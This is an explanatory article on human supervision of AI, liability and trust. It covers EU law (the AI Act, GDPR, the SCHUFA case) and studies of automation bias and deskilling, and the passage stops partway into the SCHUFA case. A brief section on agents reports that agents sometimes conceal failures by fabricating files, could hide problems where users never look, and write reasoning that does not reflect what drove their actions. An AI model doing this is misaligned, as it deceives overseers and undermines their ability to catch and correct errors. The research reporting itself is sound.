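# Human Supervision of AI and the Role of Liability in Building Trust

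## What is the argument that supervision of AI needs liability, and liability brings trust?

In human supervision of AI, also called human oversight, a person monitors an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. For example, a bank officer might check an AI system's loan refusals, or a technician might be able to halt a driverless car. Lawmakers and scholars often propose supervision as the safeguard against harm from AI. Many add that supervision will work only if someone is liable when it fails, and that this liability will lead the public to trust AI. Liability is the legal duty to compensate people for harm. The European Commission, which drafts the European Union's laws, adopted much of this reasoning in 2020. By 2026 writers were applying it to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by acting on software or the world, often without a person approving each step.

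### The terms

Supervision comes in two main forms. A person *in the loop* approves each decision before it takes effect. For example, the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a policy paper written in preparation for the EU's AI legislation, suggests that only a human might be allowed to refuse a claim for social security benefits. A person *on the loop* watches the system run and steps in when needed, like someone in a driverless car with a stop button. Some arrangements fall between the two, such as letting an AI system refuse a credit card application immediately if a human can review the refusal afterwards. The Commission also counted design limits as oversight, such as making a driverless car stop when poor visibility makes its sensors unreliable, though this is a loose use of the word because nobody needs to be watching when the car stops.

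The supervisor is the person assigned to watch the system. Supervisors usually work for a deployer, the organisation that uses the system (here the benefits office or the bank). The deployer has often bought the system from a provider, the organisation that developed it or put it on the market. People who demand that "someone" answer for an AI system's mistake may mean any of these three, and making a clerk pay has very different effects from making a software company pay.

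Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. If a garage replaces the brakes on a car, for example, the mechanic has to explain a loose bolt to the foreman, who can judge the work and dismiss the mechanic for it. Liability is one form of accountability. If the brakes fail and the driver is hurt, the garage may be liable, meaning that it owes the driver money.

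As the legal scholar Christiane Wendehorst explains in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, liability always needs a justification because it shifts a loss from the victim to the person who caused it. The most common justification is fault, and the most common kind of fault is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the garage would pay even if nobody had been careless. Under product liability, the maker or seller of the brake pads would pay if the pads were defective.

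Trust is a person's willingness to rely on something that could harm them. A driver who pulls out into traffic without testing the brakes trusts the garage that serviced them. Trustworthiness is whether the thing deserves that reliance, in this case whether the brakes hold. People often trust bad garages and distrust good ones. Researchers call trust calibrated when it rises and falls with how reliable the thing is.

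Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust a machine. Jascha Bareis, in *The trustification of AI* (2024), quotes the philosopher Karen Jones, who held that an old car can be reliable but that we can only trust things that have wills. On her view, a patient can rely on a diagnostic program but can trust only the people behind it. That would support the case for liability, since liability falls on people and companies and gives the public a reason to trust them. EU lawmakers have not settled the question, and Bareis found no definition of trust in the EU's regulatory framework for AI.

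### The argument in five steps

1. AI systems make mistakes that harm people, and an AI system cannot itself answer for the harm.
2. So people must supervise AI systems.
3. Supervision is empty unless someone answers when it fails.
4. Liability makes someone answer.
5. People rely on systems for which someone answers.

If all five steps hold, a government that wants the public to trust AI should make someone liable for what AI does. But the steps are different kinds of claims, and evidence that supports one often doesn't help support another.

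Hardly anyone disputes the observation that AI systems make harmful mistakes. The claim that they cannot answer for the harm is partly moral (blaming a program achieves nothing) and partly legal (a program owns nothing to pay with). A legislature could change the legal part. Companies are not human beings either, and the law lets them own property and lets their victims sue them. In 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution with a plea for "electronic personhood", which Wendehorst describes as much quoted and much criticised. An AI system with legal personality and its own fund could in principle pay its victims, though someone would still have to provide the money.

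The demand that people supervise AI is moral and political, and it does not follow just from the fact that AI makes harmful mistakes. A society could also respond by banning the system, testing it harder before release, or insuring the victims. Supervision is the better choice only if a supervisor can notice errors and act on them, which is a question of fact. The usual case for supervision includes little discussion of that question. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025), for instance, presents oversight as a way to design accountability into a system from the start, so that people need not work out afterwards who was responsible for a harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, is more careful and wrote that the effectiveness of oversight depends significantly on how organisations design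 it and carry it out.

"Supervision is empty unless someone answers" has two readings. It may be a moral and legal point, that a duty nobody can enforce hardly counts as a duty. Or it may mean that supervisors pay less attention, and their employers spend less on supervision, when they face no penalty for failure. Experiments and accident records can test the second reading. Neither reading settles who should answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a reviewer who approves three hundred of an AI agent's proposals a day, and concludes that these approvals do not move responsibility away from the organisation. Such a reviewer risks becoming what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human who takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled.

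A legal right to compensation does little for a victim who cannot prove their case. In 2020, EU product liability rules required someone injured by a self-driving car to prove that the car was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. The European Commission conceded that all three might be difficult to prove with an AI system.

The last step, that liability brings trust, is an empirical claim about how people behave, which surveys and experiments can test. It is easy to confuse with a claim about how people *should* behave. Suppose a bank promises to refund every mistake its AI system makes, and many customers start using the system, though it is as error-prone as before. Customers trust the system more even though it is no more trustworthy. Defenders of the argument reply that having to pay refunds will lead the bank to improve the system, so trust and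 trustworthiness will rise together. This is another empirical claim, about how companies respond to the threat of paying.

If one of its factual claims is false, the argument from trust fails, but there may be other reasons for liability. Victims may deserve compensation whether or not liability increases trust in AI.

### Where the argument came from

The worry in the first step is called the responsibility gap, a term from Andreas Matthias's 2004 article *The responsibility gap*. Matthias began with the ordinary rule that the operator is responsible for the consequences when a machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle that was burning normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible. Matthias thought this rule fair because responsibility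 requires control, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. The operating manual gives the operator that control by describing what the machine will do.

Machines that learn while they work undermine this arrangement. Matthias imagined an office lift that adjusts itself to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own parameters since leaving the factory. The delay is also not a flaw in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concluded that nobody controls such a machine well enough to be justly held responsible for what it does. Society would have to give up these machines, which he thought unrealistic,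 or face the responsibility gap.

Matthias treated moral responsibility and legal liability together for most of the article, but they differ in this case. A strict liability rule could make the manufacturer pay for the missed meeting without a finding that anyone was careless, and he pointed out that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. So the law may be able to close the gap in compensation even if nobody deserves the blame.

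Matthias also had little faith in supervision, which is more awkward for the five-step argument. He wrote that a human expert cannot supervise a machine that has better information than the expert or works too fast to follow. He remarked that requiring a human expert to check each result would defeat the purpose of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. The argument's opening premise comes from Matthias, but he denied the next step for what he saw as a growing number of machines.

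The European Commission's white paper of February 2020 addressed supervision, liability and trust together. The Commission said that lack of trust was a main factor holding back the use of AI. It proposed an "ecosystem of trust", a set of rules meant to give citizens the confidence to take up AI and companies the legal certainty to build it. Human oversight was one of the requirements it proposed for high-risk systems. The Commission also warned that opaque systems make harmful decisions hard to trace, so victims may lack the evidence to win compensation.

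A companion document, the European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), stated that rules on safety and liability "create trust in these technologies, a prerequisite for their uptake". The passage cites no study, and it shows that the Commission wanted trust so that people and firms would use more AI, which is a different aim from calibrated trust. The Commission repeated the reasoning in its 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive, which it withdrew in February 2025. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the main EU measure left in this area is a revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026.

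The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders (2026) make a more recent and blunter version of the argument in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, a Guardian essay responding to a German court ruling against Google. According to Giovanni Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, a regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction on 28 May 2026 to a publishing house that Google's AI search summaries had wrongly described as running subscription scams. Google argued that users can check the summaries for themselves, but the court rejected this defence and treated the summaries as Google's own statements.

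Schneier and Sanders want the law to treat an AI agent like a human one, so that whoever deploys it is responsible for what it does. They cite Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline later refused to honour. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and lost. If it had won, they reason, every company would have a motive to replace its staff with software, because nobody would be liable for the software's mistakes.

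The next example is a partnership between Visa and OpenAI to build personal agents that make purchases for customers. Will Visa take responsibility when an agent buys something a customer did not want? "And if Visa won't, why would anyone trust the system?"

The question is a good one, but it supports only part of the argument. It suggests that people will avoid a purchasing agent when nobody answers for its mistakes, but not that they will use one once somebody does, since they may have other reasons to keep an agent away from their money. The argument also leaves out supervision almost entirely. Schneier and Sanders expect liability to improve the product directly, by forcing Google to invest in its summaries until serious errors become very rare. They estimate that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries a second. That assumes every search produces a summary, but even a small fraction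 of that number would be far more than human reviewers could check. Google could point only to the user as a supervisor.

### Who doubts it

*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) criticizes the law for assuming that people can oversee algorithms effectively, although research has found that they do it poorly.

Others argue that liability will drive useful AI off the market. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* says some chatbot companies might shut down in any country whose courts follow the Munich court. Schneier and Sanders accept that companies may be unable to run AI lawyers and doctors at a profit, and say they are "OK with this outcome".

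A last group thinks trust is the wrong goal. The advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch objected to the EU's draft ethics guidelines under the title *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) proposes basing oversight on "structured distrust", with people verifying and challenging an AI system at every stage of its life.

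## Can people who supervise AI catch its mistakes?

Structured distrust, like other forms of human oversight, works only if people notice when an AI system is wrong. Sometimes they do, but in several experiments, people who saw a wrong answer from an AI system did worse than they did without AI, and expertise only partly protected them.

AI can help a person even if that person can't supervise it. For example, a doctor who copied every answer from an accurate program might make fewer mistakes than before, but wouldn't catch any of the program's mistakes.

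Researchers in Beijing asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to examine 200 MRI scans of knees and say whether a ligament had torn. Each clinician read all the scans twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI system's diagnosis on the screen and once without it. The researchers randomised which came first. Average accuracy was 87.2% without the AI and 96.4% with it. The clinicians still made 290 mistakes with the AI's help. In 132 of these (45.5%), a clinician who read the scan correctly without the AI got it wrong when shown a wrong diagnosis from the AI.

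The AI was wrong in about 9% of the readings, and the clinicians still gave the right answer in about two-thirds of those cases, so clinicians and AI together did better than either alone. But when the AI was wrong about a scan that a clinician had read correctly alone, the clinician ended up with a wrong answer about a quarter of the time. When the AI was right, fewer than 1% of the clinicians' correct answers became wrong, so ordinary inconsistency explains little of the effect.

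These clinicians had good conditions for supervising. The researchers had shown them examples of the AI's errors, displayed its confidence in each diagnosis and told them not to rely on it completely. The researchers later interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all denied that the AI had misled them. A hospital could not find out whether its supervisors miss errors just by asking them.

### Following wrong advice

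Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation.

An experiment on mammograms found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

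The researchers made up the suggestions, no patient's treatment depended on the answers, and real systems err far less often than 12 times in 40. So the experiment shows that wrong advice can sway radiologists, including very experienced ones, but not how often this happens in hospitals.

The problem may not be limited to AI. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice but attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy about equally in both cases. If that holds generally, asking a colleague for a second opinion would carry a similar risk.

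People also leave AI mistakes uncorrected because fixing them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Many offices make this worse by letting supervisors approve with one click but asking for a written explanation of every objection.

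An AI system can also mislead a supervisor by failing to flag something. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. The readers' median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and its designers deliberately included many AI errors. But it suggests that people take the absence of a warning as reassurance, which is dangerous when their job is to catch what the system misses.

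### Fading attention and fading skill

Supervision gets harder as AI gets better. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that if AI models rarely make errors, clinicians may become less vigilant and miss the few that occur. If an AI system errs once in 1,000 cases, a clerk who checks 50 cases a day will see an error only about once every four working weeks.

Laboratory studies can't easily reproduce how rare errors are in practice, because researchers need many errors to get enough data. Real supervisors have less reason to expect an error than the radiologists in the mammogram experiment did, but more reason to care about one, so it's hard to know whether they are better or worse at catching errors.

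Poor supervision of a good system may still be safer than good supervision of a bad one. If a system errs once in 1,000 cases and the clerk catches only half of its errors, one case in 2,000 ends with an uncaught error. If a system errs once in 20 cases and the clerk catches 90% of its errors, one case in 200 does. But nearly all the safety in the first arrangement comes from the AI system, so pointing to the clerk to reassure the public would be misleading.

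A supervisor also has to know how to do the job. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them, and asks when the lawyer will lose the ability to spot a strategic omission. People keep this skill through practice, which the lawyer no longer gets when AI does the drafting.

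The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues, whose study Sánchez reviews, looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 1,443 colonoscopies done without the AI, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so seasonal changes or a different mix of patients might explain some of the fall.

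*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed, but the difference was not statistically significant. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI, but their rate after its removal did not differ significantly from their rate at the start. Six of the 13 doctors ended with lower detection rates, five with higher rates and two with about the same.

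Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If so, the loss of skill may be temporary. That would reassure hospitals that might switch the AI off, but it is less reassuring for supervision, because supervisors work alongside the AI every day, as the Polish doctors did.

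### Approval by habit

Even alert, skilled supervisors struggle when they have too much to review. A reviewer who approves three hundred of an AI agent's proposals in an eight-hour day has about a minute and a half for each if they take no breaks.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents make every problem of supervision worse. An agent carrying out a task, such as changing a company's software, often stops to ask its user for permission. After enough of these requests, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. Users also want the task finished, which gives them a reason to approve requests even though they are meant to object when something is wrong.

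To supervise an agent carefully, a user would have to follow its plan, reasoning, tool use and output, but agents generate all this faster than people can review it, so people take shortcuts. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced software developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. They lose touch with code that they are supposed to review, and then struggle to fix even simple faults in it. In this way, people stop supervising effectively while formally remaining in the loop, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that the work of oversight itself makes them worse at it.

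In her 1983 article on the "irony of automation", Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more a machine does, the less practice and awareness its operator has. The operator is therefore least ready to step in when the machine fails.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a risk specific to AI. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems, so if tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would be less tiring to read but more misleading. They give no evidence that this has happened. They also cite work showing that agents sometimes conceal their failures, for example by fabricating files. An agent that could predict what its user never inspects could hide problems there.

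One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that users of agents have to authorise actions rather than judge search results, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The point about speed is plausible but hard to test. Much of their evidence on agents consists of developers' own reports, and most of the stronger evidence comes from older kinds of automation. Nobody has shown that people cannot learn to supervise agents well.

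### Errors that a supervisor cannot see

Some output is too hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to verify. It also describes a simulation in which 223 healthcare professionals were much more likely to make the right decision when the AI's advice was correct, but were less accurate with wrong advice than with no AI at all.

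Doctors can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through written cases, some of them with access to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Their median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little. Sánchez hypothesizes that checking a complete diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. By contrast, a radiologist can check a mark on a scan just by looking at the marked spot.

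Other errors are invisible to a supervisor who sees one case at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns that a patient may have a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who tested it on 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor can see that one alert is wrong, but can't tell from one patient what share of cases the model misses.

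AI developers often propose explanations as the remedy, so that a supervisor can see why a system reached its answer. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 experiment with deliberately biased AI models. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by over 11 percentage points, and by about nine points when the predictions came with explanations. The explanations helped little even though, as the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes, they clearly showed that the AI was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

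The reasoning an AI agent writes out as it works can also mislead a supervisor. Mitchell and colleagues cite work showing that this reasoning does not always reflect what drove the agent's actions.

### Does giving a person the final say improve results?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. The paper measures differences using Hedges' *g*, which is expressed in standard deviations, with 0.2 considered small and 0.8 large.

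On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, the AI was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, and the two together were right 69% of the time. In classifying images of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people scored 81%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

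In these experiments, giving a person the final say tended to lower accuracy on tasks where AI outperformed people. This counts against the idea that society can make AI safe by adding a person. The AI systems tested are old, but stronger ones would make the problem worse, because AI now does better than people at many more tasks than it did in 2023.

There are reasons to want a supervisor besides average accuracy. A person who makes a few ordinary decisions worse might prevent one disastrous decision, or hear an appeal from somebody whose circumstances the system never recorded. The experiments mostly did not measure these benefits. Vaccaro and colleagues also found very large differences between experiments. In the knee-scan study, for example, clinicians were slightly less accurate than the AI and still improved on its results.

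Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the pessimistic average is largely due to how researchers set up the experiments. They reexamined the 74 papers that had reported those experiments. In a typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included such feedback. The estimated effect of combining people and AI was slightly positive with feedback (*g* = 0.12) and slightly negative without it (*g* = −0.17), though neither estimate clearly differed from zero.

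Explanations seemed to help only when people also got feedback (*g* = 0.30). When people had explanations but no feedback, the person and the AI together clearly did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). This may be because people cannot learn whether an explanation is a good or bad sign until they find out which answers were right. But Berger and colleagues compared different studies, none of which varied feedback experimentally, and they call the evidence tentative.

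Supervisors may do best where they soon find out whether the AI was right, but many never do. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, so a clerk who approves an AI's mistaken refusals can't learn from them.

### Green's case against requiring supervision

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green applied this kind of evidence to government policy in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of algorithms in government. He argued that people can't do what these policies require, and that the policies therefore make flawed tools look legitimate. For example, an agency that wants to buy an unreliable program for predicting benefit fraud can answer critics by promising that a caseworker will review each prediction. The promise is easy to give, but the program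 is no more reliable. Agencies and vendors can then avoid accountability for the harm that follows.

The experiments strongly support the first part of Green's argument, though "unable" is too strong for cases like the knee scans, where clinicians caught most of the AI's errors. The second part is about how agencies behave, which laboratory experiments cannot show. An agency might have bought the same bad program even without an oversight rule. But the argument does not require every agency to act in bad faith, only that an oversight requirement lets officials stop asking whether they should use the tool at all.

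Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm in the first place and to produce evidence that their proposed supervision would work. This moves the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to show, for example, that caseworkers do catch errors. The public would then review the proposal, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

### Can better design fix supervision?

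Other researchers accept most of this evidence and conclude that organisations should design supervision properly. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a supervisor is effective if and only if four conditions are met. The supervisor must be able to change what happens (causal power) and understand the system and the situation well enough to know when to step in (epistemic access). They must also have self-control, which includes staying attentive and acting on their own judgement, and want to do the job well (fitting intentions). For example, a bank clerk who cannot reverse a refusal lacks causal power, and one who earns a bonus for speed may lack fitting intentions.

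These conditions come from conceptual analysis, and researchers have tested some much more than others. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, people made the final decision, so almost everyone had causal power. That was plainly not enough, but because so few people lacked it, the experiments cannot show how much worse people do without it.

Epistemic access has had the most attention. Explanations alone have helped little, and feedback looks promising but needs proper experiments. Sánchez describes a discouraging trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who saw AI advice containing deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who saw advice without them. The trial included no untrained physicians, so the course may have helped somewhat.

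Another approach is to hide the AI's advice when it is likely to mislead. The knee-scan researchers estimated that this would cut automation bias by 41.7%, and *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation study, found that it can improve how well people and AI perform together. Both results are calculations, and real clinicians might react to missing advice the way the breast-screening readers reacted to missing prompts.

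The evidence on self-control mostly documents the problem, such as the annotators who left errors alone when correcting them was tedious. Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies, including having supervisors record their own view before they see the AI's, take compulsory breaks, rotate between tasks, or regularly do the work without AI. Researchers have tested a few such measures, including designs that make people think before they accept an answer. But Mitchell and colleagues note early signs that users dislike designs that reduce their reliance on AI, which gives companies a reason not to adopt them. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a survey of earlier reviews, found that those reviews mostly recommended remedies without evaluating how well they worked.

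Fitting intentions may be the condition most relevant to liability. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can help reduce automation bias, and at least one trial has varied physicians' share of responsibility. But a supervisor who fears liability still lacks epistemic access if they do not understand the output. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which drew on workshops and research about work design, instead emphasises making the work motivating and satisfying.

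Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a broader framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, partly in response to Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and distinguish three ways of doing this, from least to most demanding. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, a person spots bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, people and AI together do better than either alone.

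Many studies have tested whether people catch AI errors and whether people and AI together outperform either alone, with mixed results. The colonoscopy studies come closest to testing whether people can take over from a failing AI. They measured doctors who had to work without the AI, but none of those doctors had to take over mid-procedure from a system that was failing.

Gaube and colleagues also want organisations to divide oversight into layers. A radiologist might correct individual reports, a developer might watch for errors across thousands of cases, and a compliance officer might enforce the rules. The sepsis model shows why this is sensible, since doctors at the bedside could not see a failure that was obvious to researchers with the records of 38,455 stays. The framework as a whole is still a proposal. Its creators have applied a template for documenting oversight to several fields,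 but as worked examples rather than trials.

The largest real-world success comes from a randomised trial with about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 for the standard reading by two radiologists, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Well-designed supervision may explain this result, but the trial does not prove that it does. The trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so nobody can tell how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught.

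Mitchell and colleagues suggest that deployers test supervisors directly by planting known errors in an AI system's output and counting how many they catch. A hospital could use the count to decide when someone needs a break or more training, and to show the sceptical public Green describes how well its supervisors catch errors. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the scores to judge employees. Supervisors might then learn to look for planted errors and miss the real ones.

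## What does the law ask of human supervisors?

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the organisations that make, sell and use AI, and its two articles on human oversight place no duties on the supervisors themselves. Article 14 requires the provider to build a system that people can supervise, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign suitable people to supervise it. A bank clerk who approves an AI system's mistaken refusal has broken neither article, though the bank may have. Neither article requires a deployer to measure how many mistakes its supervisors catch, by planting errors or in any other way.

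Both articles apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and the administration of justice. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, so the high-risk class also includes AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices.

### Duties on the provider

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the provision as it stood in July 2026, lists what the system must enable a supervisor to do:

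- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it, with a button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

The provider can build human supervision measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. For example, the provider of a hiring program might build in a button that reverses a rejection and tell employers to have a recruiter read every rejected application.

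The law sets a minimum number of supervisors only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as by matching faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, though a false match can be especially damaging in these areas.

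Awareness of automation bias is much harder to engineer than a stop button. Andreas Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, describes the result of the knee-scan experiment in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* as the kind of failure that Article 14 anticipates but cannot prevent. The wording also makes the duty fairly easy to meet. The provider has to *enable* supervisors to stay aware of the bias, "as appropriate and proportionate", so a paragraph in the manual might be enough.

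The Act partly answers Ben Green's objection that oversight rules make flawed tools look legitimate. Article 14 particularly targets risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these requirements, which include risk management, data governance, accuracy and cybersecurity. So on paper, a provider can't make up for an inaccurate system by promising that somebody will check it.

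### Duties on the deployer

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must monitor the system while it runs. If they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system is used to make decisions about them.

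These requirements overlap with Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective supervision. Authority corresponds to causal power, while competence and training correspond to epistemic access. But Article 26 does much less to ensure that supervisors stay attentive and want to do the job well. It sets no limit on how many cases a supervisor handles in a day, no minimum time for each case and no rule against bonuses for speed. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. A regulator could argue that a reviewer who has to approve three hundred proposals a day lacks "the necessary support", but the wording doesn't settle this.

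Regulators may also struggle to tell whether a supervisor has real authority. Bauer points out that they can see whether a deployer assigned and trained someone, but that this is a poor guide to whether that person can overrule the system in practice. Similarly, under the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification, on which it consulted until June 2026, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't in fact overturn its output. The logs may help a little if they record what supervisors did, because an inspector could then look for, for example, a clerk who approved every refusal within four seconds.

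### The delay

Regulators cannot enforce these duties yet. The rules for Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Articles 14 and 26 will apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028.

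Lawmakers said the delay was mainly because the technical standards that would show providers how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The missing standards matter a lot for oversight because Article 14 requires systems that people can supervise "effectively" but has no test of effectiveness.

Many high-risk systems will be exempt for longer, because the Act will not apply to those already on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that sells one copy of a hiring program in 2027 can keep selling the same program to new employers in 2030. AI companies update their products constantly, so the reach of the exemption will depend heavily on which changes count as significant. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

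The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applies to all AI systems. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers thought the original duty was too heavy a burden, particularly for small companies. Until December 2027, the weaker duty is the closest thing in the Act to a training requirement for most supervisors.

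### Decisions with nobody in the loop

An older EU law already limits fully automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

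The article allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. All three cases require safeguards. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, people can put their own point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

The word "solely" makes it tempting to add a person who does very little. If a clerk glances at each refusal before it goes out, has a human taken the decision? The leading ruling on Article 22 is *Case C‑634/21* (2023) from the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit-scoring company in the case.

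A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court called OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

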